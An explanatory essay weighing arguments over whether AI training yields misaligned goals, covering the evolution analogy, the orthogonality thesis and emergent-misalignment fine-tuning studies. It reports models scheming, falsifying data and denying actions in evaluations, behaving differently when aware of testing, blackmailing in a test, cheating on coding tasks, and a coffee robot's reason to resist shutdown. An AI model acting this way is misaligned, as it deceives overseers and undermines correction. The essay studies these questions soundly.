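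The last of these closely resembles the behaviour Carlsmith describes. But the goals that testers wrote into the model's instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. If a model deceives people in pursuit of a goal it has just been given, that shows it can reason like a schemer, which supports the assumption behind Byrnes's argument, but not that training gave it a hidden goal of its own. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported similar findings for OpenAI's next models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or denied what it had done, and Apollo judged that neither it nor GPT-5.2 was likely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming.

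Good results on such tests are also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere, even if it has no secret goal.

The strict counting argument also implies that a model that tried to keep its goals from changing would almost always be protecting goals nobody intended, because training would have picked them more or less at random. Finding a model that tried to protect the goals its developers wanted would count against the argument, but only slightly, because a model with unwelcome goals would have more reason to hide them.

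## Human evolution as evidence that AI will acquire the wrong goals

The counting argument concerns goals that a training process *could* produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI add a case from history, in which a long process of selection produced minds that wanted something else. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares AI training with human evolution. In outline, the argument runs:

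1. Natural selection favoured our ancestors' traits only for helping to spread their genes.
2. The humans it produced want other things, such as sweet food and sex, which used to go along with spreading genes.
3. Better technology let people satisfy these wants in ways that spread no genes, such as sucralose and contraception.
4. AI training likewise favours whatever scores well, and developers do not choose the motives behind the score.
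5. So an AI system will come to want things that merely go along with a good score, and will pursue them in ways nobody intended once it has the power.

Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugary and fatty food led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small mismatch between taste and health into a large one, and he expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to break down in a similar way. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases the book as saying that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other settings from how it evolved or learned.

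Yudkowsky offers a reason why human abilities carried over from the savannah to the Moon landings while human motives drifted away from reproduction. In a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he writes that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief, because it leads to wrong predictions, which training then corrects. Training does not correct a goal that produces the right behaviour in every training example and the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

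### Possibility and prediction

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes the book as attacking the intuition that developers will end up with friendly AI if they keep selecting systems that respond in a friendly way. Anyone who treats this as certain is assuming that a system always wants whatever its selection process favoured. Humans are a counterexample, because natural selection favoured reproduction for billions of years, yet many people knowingly choose to have no children.

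Even a forum post called *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much. It points out that natural selection is not a person and has no goals, but this makes no difference because the rule is about what selection favours. The post also argues that most people do want descendants who resemble them, which is what spreading one's genes amounts to. Even if most people do, those who don't still break the rule.

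Yudkowsky and Soares make the much stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Evolution supports that forecast only if it is analogous to AI training, with the same causes at work in both.

### Dogs and image classifiers

Dog breeding shows that selection can produce minds that want what they were selected to want. Another forum post, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, argues that breeding is a better comparison than human evolution because breeders, like AI developers, choose both the surroundings and the behaviour to reward. Dogs have smaller adrenal glands than wolves and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face gives them a strong burst of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted,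 and the exceptions are mostly breeds that people selected for aggression.

Ordinary machine learning provides another parallel. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, the character Simplicia objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. For example, a network trained to label photographs learns to do that.

These examples refute the claim that selection always produces the wrong goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Before contraception, wanting sex did lead to children, so an observer 50,000 years ago could have concluded that human desires served reproduction very well. The argument is about what happens once new options appear, and dogs have never invented any for themselves. The post on breeding describes how superintelligent dogs might replace us with ideal owners, who would love them and play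 with them more than any human could. Image classifiers are even less informative because they don't want anything. The examples therefore narrow the argument to a claim about new conditions.

The post adds that people who bred dogs for intelligence would also have plenty of time to breed them for good character. Similarly, developers could pause to check a model's goals as its abilities grow.

Evolved tastes are also less mysterious than the book suggests. According to the magazine Sapiens, many carnivores gain little from detecting sugar and now have only a broken version of a gene for tasting it. A biologist who knew that our ancestors ate fruit could therefore have guessed that we would like sweet things, and even sweeter ones if somebody made them, though it would have been much harder to guess that one of them would be ice cream.

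### Genes and parameters

Quintin Pope's main objection is that natural selection and gradient descent change different things. He first made it in 2022 and developed it in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain with a learning method and reward circuits that respond to things like sugar. The brain then learns its values from experience. Pope compares the genome to an AI system's training code, and the connections between neurons to the network's parameters, which gradient descent adjusts directly.

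Pope compares instilling a particular value through genes to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape its fuselage before takeoff. Our remote ancestors also had no *concept* of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that valued it. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts of human values from its training data, which developers can build on.

Pope also denies that modern humans are Stone Age minds in new surroundings. He argues that everyone learns from scratch, so comparing our ancestors with us is like comparing two separate training runs on different data. A child comes to want ice cream because eating it activates the child's reward circuits. Pope's lesson for AI developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits that this is not easy, partly because developers often use a learned reward function whose exact workings they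 don't know.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) applies the same reasoning to the *sharp left turn*, a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step natural selection takes. To recreate this situation, developers would have to put a second learner inside their training process, give it an objective that leaves out what they want and billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure that holds no lessons for other companies because they would not use landmines anyway.

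Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, agree. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they compare natural selection to training an algorithm that itself trains a network, which makes the network's quirks hard to predict. They think childhood is a better guide to AI training, and conclude that "you do get what you train for". For example, people who grow up in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly think so too.

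### Replies to Pope

Pope has found a relevant difference between evolution and gradient descent. Natural selection had very little control over what each brain learned, which helps explain why people don't care about their genes. But the book's argument also depends on a second cause, that different goals can lead to the same behaviour until conditions change, and this applies to gradient descent too. Gradient descent adjusted every parameter of the CoinRun player, which still learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

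His advice about rewards has a related weakness. Developers can withhold rewards for bad actions only if those actions come up in training. If a system never has the chance to take over a data centre, developers never get to withhold a reward for doing so. They can simulate the opportunity, but the system may notice that it is not real.

Byrnes expects capable AI to create new conditions for itself, as humans did. People came up with ideas, selected the good ones and built on them, which gave them choices their ancestors never faced, from birth control to video games. Byrnes says Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they select and accumulate them. AI systems that could come up with ideas, select them and build on them without human help would soon make choices far outside their training.

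Pope says that if we understand why human abilities grew rapidly, and the reason does not apply to AI, we should not use evolution to forecast AI progress, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that this standard would rule out almost every argument that predicts one case from a class of similar ones. But Pope's standard is sensible when we know the whole cause. If a man's father and grandfather both died at 50 in road accidents, those deaths give his doctor no reason to worry about his heart. Mowshowitz's objection is stronger if evolution's result had several causes, because Pope would then have to show that none of them applies to AI.

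Biologists and psychologists also disagree about how much genes determine. Answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes says, like Pope, that evolution mostly designs a way of learning. But he notes that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby give learning within a lifetime less importance, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to their view. If genes fix human motives in more detail than Pope thinks, natural selection had more control over those motives, and its failure to make people want to reproduce is more worrying.

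Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* defends the comparison mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the average change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness increases fastest. Gradient descent calculates this kind of step directly, which is much more efficient. The similarity in direction is real, but Pope's objection is about what each step changes.

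### The advantage of a small genome

The book's online supplement accepts that genes differ from parameters, but argues that the difference makes AI *more* dangerous. According to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, natural selection had only about 750 megabytes of DNA to work with, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors did better if they seemed friendly, and the simplest way to make them seem like good friends was to make them good friends. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of conversational patterns, so it can make a system look friendly in many situations without making it a friend. The supplement adds that an AI system does not have to become friendly to imitate friendly people, just as it does not have to become drunk to predict what drunk people will say.

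Pope had already responded to a shorter version of this argument, which Yudkowsky gave in a podcast interview. Pope sees no particular reason why evolution would favour simple solutions more than gradient descent does if both were training the same network. The experiments with seven-bit strings showed that gradient descent also strongly prefers simple functions. The supplement claims that this preference is weaker than evolution's, and that in large models it is too weak to make real friendliness the easier solution, but nobody has measured whether that is true.

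If the supplement is right, the comparison with evolution becomes harder to use. Yudkowsky and Soares say that human friendship is weak evidence about AI because gradient descent works so differently from natural selection, so they need to explain why the human taste for sucralose is stronger evidence. They could answer that friendship depended on the small genome, while the taste for sucralose depended only on several goals fitting the same training.

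A commenter on "The Evolution Argument Sucks" restated this answer without relying on evolution, arguing that optimising a complicated system until it scores well does not tell you *how* it achieves the score, so you cannot confidently predict what it will do in new conditions. This seems right, but it supports uncertainty rather than near-certain disaster. To get from one to the other, Yudkowsky and Soares add that most goals that would make an AI system enjoy acting nice would have terrible results if it pursued them to the limit. This is another counting argument, and it needs an account of which goals training tends to produce.

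### Cookies and dragons

Barnett and colleagues answer the counting step with an analogy. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous, or she might be planning to poison everyone. Nobody would suspect her just because one could say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous.

The two cases differ, though, because we have met many people with brains like hers, and almost none were poisoners. Also, no one repeatedly adjusted her brain until she offered cookies. Yudkowsky and Soares say chatbots learn to sound friendly through this kind of adjustment, so their friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside. The parallel doesn't refute that claim, but it does show that a lack of evidence for good motives is not evidence for bad ones.

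The essay's central complaint is that the book's theory is unfalsifiable. The book's website lists six kinds of evidence for "alien drives", including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that often cheated on coding tasks, and Grok's antisemitic outbursts. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare and distinctly human vices. The examples therefore provide little support for *alien* drives. But as a commenter pointed out, human-like motives would not make AI safe, because one ordinary selfish person with superhuman powers could be a disaster.

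Another commenter defended the theory by saying that the worst behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. That is possible, but if scandals are evidence for the theory, their absence must be evidence against it. Suppose alien drives and human-like drives start out equally likely, and the chance of a scandal in a given year is 90% with alien drives and 60% with human-like ones. A scandal then raises the probability of alien drives from 50% to 60%, and a year without one lowers it from 50% to 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that neither observation counts for much, but they can't count the scandals and ignore the good behaviour.

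They also argue that developers will get only one try, since a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct it. In another parallel, Barnett and colleagues argue that engineering cleverer humans over many generations would eventually produce people who could easily defeat everybody else, but that there would be many intermediate stages at which to notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar objection by imagining people who enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will one day "look at each other and nod and then roast you."

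The dragon example is not evidence, as Barnett and colleagues say, but it does show a condition that their parallel must meet. Intermediate stages help only if problems appear during them and the fixes still work later. Enhanced children would take about 20 years to grow up, and would have human brains and parents. AI companies release new models every few months, and a model that was scheming would hide it. Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept finding and fixing faults. This is good evidence that the method works, but only for systems that cannot resist being corrected.

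### People who care about others

Humans also feature in arguments for optimism. In 2022 Alex Turner and Pope argued that researchers should study how people acquire their values, because people are the only known general intelligences that have any. Nobody knows how to write a program that cares about diamonds, but some people care about them, so there must be an explanation of how a mind can come to do so. Turner and Pope imagine that aliens once solved this problem, forgot how, and left behind a few billion protein computers, some of which share your values, and they argue that examining those computers would be an obvious priority.

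Parents care about babies and vegans care about chickens, which disproves the claim that no intelligent being can value creatures much weaker than itself. Turner and Pope want to find the mechanism behind this care first and then see whether it carries over to AI systems, rather than predict that AI systems will be kind because people are.

One reader objected that empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and that AI systems will not face the same pressures. The reader concluded that any plan that relies on empathy is hopelessly naive. Turner replied that this argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, planes could not fly, since they never faced evolutionary pressure for flight. He is right that engineers can copy a mechanism without repeating its history. The objection still supports the narrower claim that AI systems won't acquire empathy automatically. It is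 also much harder to test whether an AI system really cares about people than to test whether a wing produces lift.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that human kindness depended on details of our evolution. Male lions also evolved, and they routinely kill other lions' cubs. If evolution started over from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values again. Turner and Pope think this hardly matters, because nobody plans to build AI by rerunning evolution. But if children learn kindness only because they inherit certain social drives, a network without those drives may learn something else from the same examples.

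Human kindness has also developed under limits. Most people live among others who are about as strong as they are, so cruelty tends to be risky. Healthy people have a selfish reason to support rules that protect the sick, because they may fall ill themselves. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) describes AI systems as "unconstrained by the social norms and institutional structures" that people live under. We have less evidence about how people behave without such limits, and how humans treat most farm animals is not encouraging.

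A defender of the optimistic view replied that people vary widely in how much they care about others. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits of selection, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, and deliberate training could apply far more. This is a reason to think kindness can increase, but the kindness of such a person has usually not been tested by having power over the whole world.

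### Eight billion humans

Jacob Cannell draws the opposite conclusion from human evolution. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that natural selection succeeded by its own measure, because humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He says "all that matters is the score", so it makes no difference that people rarely think about their genes.

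Critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common *relative* to their rivals, not large populations. To put invented numbers on one commenter's example, suppose that animals without gene A leave 1 − 0.2*p* surviving offspring each, where *p* is the fraction of the population that carries A, and that carriers leave 0.05 more. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so A spreads until every animal has it. Each animal then leaves 0.85 offspring, and the population shrinks by 15% per generation.

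Cannell answered that the details don't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. His critics thought humans were a failure, since people pass up many opportunities to have more children. One commenter cited a world average of 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 that keeps a population stable. He or she expected groups that want more children to replace those that don't. Another thought that culture now changes too fast for genes to catch up.

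Even if we accept Cannell's measure, the human case is subject to a selection effect. As Cannell points out, nobody would be here to discuss the matter if human intelligence had led to early extinction. He adds that if clever species often became too clever to reproduce, we should expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early elephants. But the absence of ruins could be explained just as well by no earlier species having become clever enough to build cities. We would then have only one case, and any observers in it were bound to find that their species had survived.

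This success has also come while people still depend on reproduction. A character in "The Standard Analogy" suggests that if people could copy their minds into another format, they would see no reason to keep DNA. "The Evolution Argument Sucks" replies that selection favours the spread of traits, not of DNA itself, and notes that animals do not fill their cells with spare copies of their genome, though this would take almost no resources. On that view, uploaded people who passed on their traits would still be reproducing. Either way, humans have not yet been able to copy their minds this way, so their record so far resembles that of an AI system that still depends on its developers.

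Cannell refutes the claim that a mismatch in goals must lead to immediate disaster, but his argument gives little support to the prediction that a mismatch will stay harmless as power grows.

### Evolution, childhood and AI training compared

Human evolution shows that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what it selected for, and it illustrates how those goals can stay hidden until conditions change. But it does not show that good goals are "vanishingly unlikely" in AI, which weakens the book's argument.

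Childhood resembles AI training more closely than evolution does in some ways, but it is also an imperfect guide. According to the post on selective breeding, people's brains sometimes reward them for lying, stealing or hurting others, and parents cannot switch those rewards off. Developers can choose what to reward. But a language model trained to misbehave in one narrow way may start to misbehave in many others, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The post says people's personalities do not usually swing so wildly after recent rewards, so neither evolution nor childhood would have led us to expect this effect.

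| Feature | Evolution | Childhood learning | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small changes favour what worked before | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goals that fit past conditions can misfire in new ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each change acts directly on what controls behaviour | No, on genes | Yes, on connections between neurons | Yes, on parameters |
| The learner can grasp what the trainer wants | No | Yes, increasingly with age | Yes, in capable language models |
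| Someone chooses what to reward | No, except in breeding | Partly, since genes fix the reward circuits | Yes, though learned reward functions can be wrong |
| The learner starts with inherited social drives | Selection produced them | Yes | No |
| Someone can step in when things go wrong | No, except in breeding | Yes | Yes, unless the system hides the problem or resists |

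## The orthogonality thesis and the objection that intelligence brings good values

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an AI system could become far more capable than people without coming to care about them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the general form of this assumption the *orthogonality thesis*. It says that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any *final goal*, something it wants for its own sake. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. One of these agents is brilliant and wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

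The word "almost" allows for some exceptions. Stuart Armstrong (2013) says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material.

### Possible, equally easy or likely

People use the name for at least three claims:

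- **Possibility:** for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that pursues it.
- **Equal ease:** building a highly intelligent AI with one goal is no harder than building one with another.
- **Likelihood:** the highly intelligent AI that people actually build will probably have goals that are bad for us.

Bostrom defends only the possibility claim. He rejects the claim that all goals are equally easy to give an AI, because he expects it would be easier to build one that calculates digits of pi forever than one with human values. Armstrong also defends the possibility claim, and he argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the goals of systems people could build. He says the thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

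One of Armstrong's arguments for the possibility claim concerns an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to a human-level AI that wants paperclips. The AI asks the oracle which of its options would lead to the most paperclips, and takes that option. The combined system then pursues paperclips with superhuman intelligence, and the same method works for almost any other goal. Anyone who denies the possibility claim therefore has to say that nobody could ever build an oracle.

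Armstrong also appeals to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that pursues whatever reward it receives. No real computer could run AIXI. The preprint *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* claims to refute the thesis by showing that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly, depending on the abstract computer used to define it. This is a problem for anyone who treats AIXI as the standard of intelligence, but the argument about oracles does not involve AIXI.

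The claim of equal ease has less support. According to the forum post *orthogonality is expensive*, full generality is too inefficient, so real systems will give up some of it. For example, a Go program learns which positions tend to lead to a win. Much of that knowledge would be useless if the program's goal were to lose by exactly one point.

### Cruel geniuses

The main objection to the thesis relies on *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. It runs:

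1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would discover them.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is wrong will be moved not to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent being would behave well.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls these three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute each one.

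If humans can be intelligent enough for the argument to apply, it implies that brilliant people are never cruel, but Armstrong lists several scientists who were. Shirō Ishii, a microbiologist, ran a Japanese biological weapons programme that killed prisoners in experiments. Ted Kaczynski taught mathematics at Berkeley in his twenties and later killed three people with homemade bombs.

A defender can answer that no human has been intelligent or reflective enough to count as a counterexample. Cruel geniuses cannot refute a claim about minds far beyond ours, but the defender then needs another reason to believe it. One possible reason is a trend among humans. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of people of average intelligence are cruel, but only 2% of brilliant people are. Ishii and Kaczynski would be among that 2%, and intelligence would still make people kinder on average. Cruel geniuses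 therefore refute the claim that human brilliance guarantees goodness, but not the weaker claim that intelligence makes goodness more likely.

Even if intelligence tends to bring good values in humans, it may not do so in AI. Most people start with some sympathy for others, and intelligence may help them apply it consistently, for instance by letting them see that a stranger's pain is much like their own. Intelligence could not help in this way if a mind had no sympathy to begin with.

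Another answer is that moral knowledge motivates only *rational* agents. A cruel genius may know that cruelty is wrong but fail to act on this knowledge, like a smoker who knows she should stop. The third premise then applies only to fully rational people, so cruel geniuses are no longer counterexamples.

However, this answer makes the objection less relevant to AI. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, an AI system that was irrational only because moral reasons did not motivate it could be excellent at planning, and therefore dangerous.

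### Does moral belief motivate by itself?

*Internalists* are philosophers who think that moral belief motivates by itself. If a man says that eating meat is wrong but orders a steak without reluctance, we may doubt that he believes it. People who change their moral opinions also tend to change their behaviour.

*Externalists* answer that such people already wanted to do the right thing and have only changed their minds about what it is. Many follow David Hume, who thought that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Externalists also point to people with severe depression, who may believe they ought to help a friend and yet feel no inclination to do it. Internalists can reply that depression interferes with rationality. Cruel geniuses do not settle the dispute either, since an internalist can say that they never really believed cruelty was wrong, or that a stronger desire outweighed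 their motivation to avoid it.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* argues instead that if moral truths motivate by themselves, a large part of Bostrom's graph must be empty. That depends on how strongly they motivate. If moral knowledge gives an agent only *some* reluctance to kill, a strong enough desire for paperclips can outweigh it. A large part of the graph must be empty only if moral knowledge overrides competing desires in every intelligent agent, and an internalist doesn't have to claim that.

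The objection also needs the premise that true morality favours keeping humans alive. Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's later work. If morality requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI might convert all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but gives it some probability. If, for illustration, each of the four premises has a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 13%. The moral-realist objection therefore gives only a reason to think catastrophe somewhat less likely, and can't show that intelligent machines will be safe.

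### Pinker and the paperclips

Steven Pinker's objection does not depend on moral realism. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he accepts something close to the possibility claim, writing that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". He concludes that a very intelligent machine need not want to rule the world. He attributes history's despots and serial killers to the way natural selection shaped humans.

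This is a good reply to anyone who infers from human tyrants that AI systems will crave power, but it doesn't address the usual argument, which is that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

Pinker also argues that a system which made paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints the passage. The argument is persuasive if "oblivious" means unaware, because a superintelligent system would certainly know that people do not want to become paperclips, but not if it means indifferent. A system can know what people want and not care, and this indifference is not a form of stupidity.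 A clever fraudster who empties a pensioner's bank account understands that she wants to keep her money.

This leaves Pinker's claim that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. People probably wouldn't do so on purpose, but those who are alarmed about AI expect it to happen by accident. Whether they are right depends on how training produces goals.

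### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it can support the case for danger. They give that case two premises:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise that people would lose control of an intelligent system is true of *general* intelligence, which includes all the mental abilities humans have. The premise that such a system could have any goal is true only of *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Because the word changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

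Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI system would need the general's ability to step back before it could threaten humanity, and that this ability would also let it ask whether its goals are good.

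Müller and Cannon imagine a much more capable version of AlphaGo, the Go program. According to the argument that AI is dangerous, it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but not the other two.

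Häggström replies that both premises need only instrumental intelligence, as long as it is broad enough. Stepping back can serve a fixed goal, as when the general rethinks the battle because she wants to win the war. The Go program could *consider* whether keeping promises is better, but if "better" means "wins more games of Go", the answer is often no. Intelligence helps a mind reject false ideas, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, as well as reach true ones. This reply may fail if there is a standard of "better" that does not depend on the program's goal, and Häggström acknowledges that moral realism would then matter again.

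He also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. Suppose a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. It has to judge the switch by the goal it already has, and switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal.

This reasoning seems to prove too much. People also have to judge new goals by the values they already hold, so the same reasoning would imply that they hardly ever change their final goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström answers that people, unlike the paperclip maximiser, have no clear idea of what their final goals are, if they have any. This difference matters for a machine with one precisely defined goal. But the final goals of a neural network trained by gradient descent might be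 as unclear to it as ours are to us, and reflection could then change them.

Reflecting on goals might not improve them, though. Kaczynski wrote a manifesto of about 35,000 words to justify his bombings, so he must have reflected on his goals. An agent that can question a goal won't necessarily replace it with a good one, and the second premise of the case for danger needs to establish only that. If "intelligence" means broad skill at achieving goals throughout the argument, Müller and Cannon's charge that the argument changes its subject fails. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe.

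### From "possible" to "likely"

Some arguments on the alarmed side claim too much for the orthogonality thesis. The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that the word "orthogonal" encourages a slide. Writers begin with the claim that minds with any goal *can* exist, readers take this to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated, and they conclude that friendly AI is extremely unlikely. The same reasoning would condemn every machine:

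| Step | Advanced AI | Lifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A highly intelligent AI could pursue almost any goal. | A lift could move in almost any way. |
| 2 | Most of those goals would be bad for people. | Most of those ways would be bad for passengers. |
| 3 | So the first highly intelligent AI will probably be bad for people. | So the next lift will probably be bad for passengers. |

The argument fails for lifts, as it does for Carlsmith's car parts, because nobody chooses a lift's movements at random. Someone worried about AI can reply that lift engineers know how to specify what they want and test for it, whereas AI developers do not. That difference is relevant, but it isn't part of the orthogonality thesis. The lift example refutes the argument from possibility alone, and a better argument would need evidence about how developers choose and test an AI system's goals.

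Even if intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated, that would not make bad goals likely. A car's colour has nothing to do with the power of its engine, so a customer can order a fast car in any colour. Likewise, the orthogonality thesis allows for a superintelligent AI that cares about people.

### Do language models absorb good values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn human values along with human knowledge. Given the prompt "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because human authors tend to write that. For the same reason, he says, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

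Heylighen also thinks that a mind with a single overriding goal could not cope with the real world. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider termites, sunspots, meteorites and countless other things, and find the best way to deal with each. This argument proves too much, because factories run even though their managers can't list every possible obstacle either.

He could answer that human managers have many values, which help them notice what is relevant. But a sense of relevance does not have to be moral. A burglar, for example, notices the alarm and the dog without caring about the owner.

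His claim about language models is easier to test. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in early 2025. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with other kinds of bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

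Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

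Other experiments show how much the rate can vary:

- In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training on wrong advice. Afterwards, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned.
- In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate for Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%.
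- *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad advice, of which only one changed significantly, to a rate of 18%. The researchers attribute this to the ordinary conversations they had mixed into the training data.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the change varies from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will do worst on.

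### Characters from the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's internal features before and after training, and found one that they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o led it to give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

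Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training a model on such advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. Experiments with reinforcement learning support this. Rewarding another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers also made it misaligned, although a reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written examples. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

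*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to their sources. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

Heylighen is therefore right that language models absorb values from human writing, but these include the values of villains as well as those of authors. A few thousand examples can change which values a model expresses. After learning to give bad advice about cars, GPT-4o recommended bank robbery, though it presumably still knew that this was wrong. In current models, then, knowing what people consider good does not guarantee good behaviour. A moral realist can still say that these models aren't intelligent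 enough to be counterexamples, or that they have learned only what people say about morality.

The experiments also count against the claim that all combinations of knowledge and values are equally easy to produce. A model's traits tend to change together, so a model that learns to give bad advice about cars tends to become less kind in other ways too.

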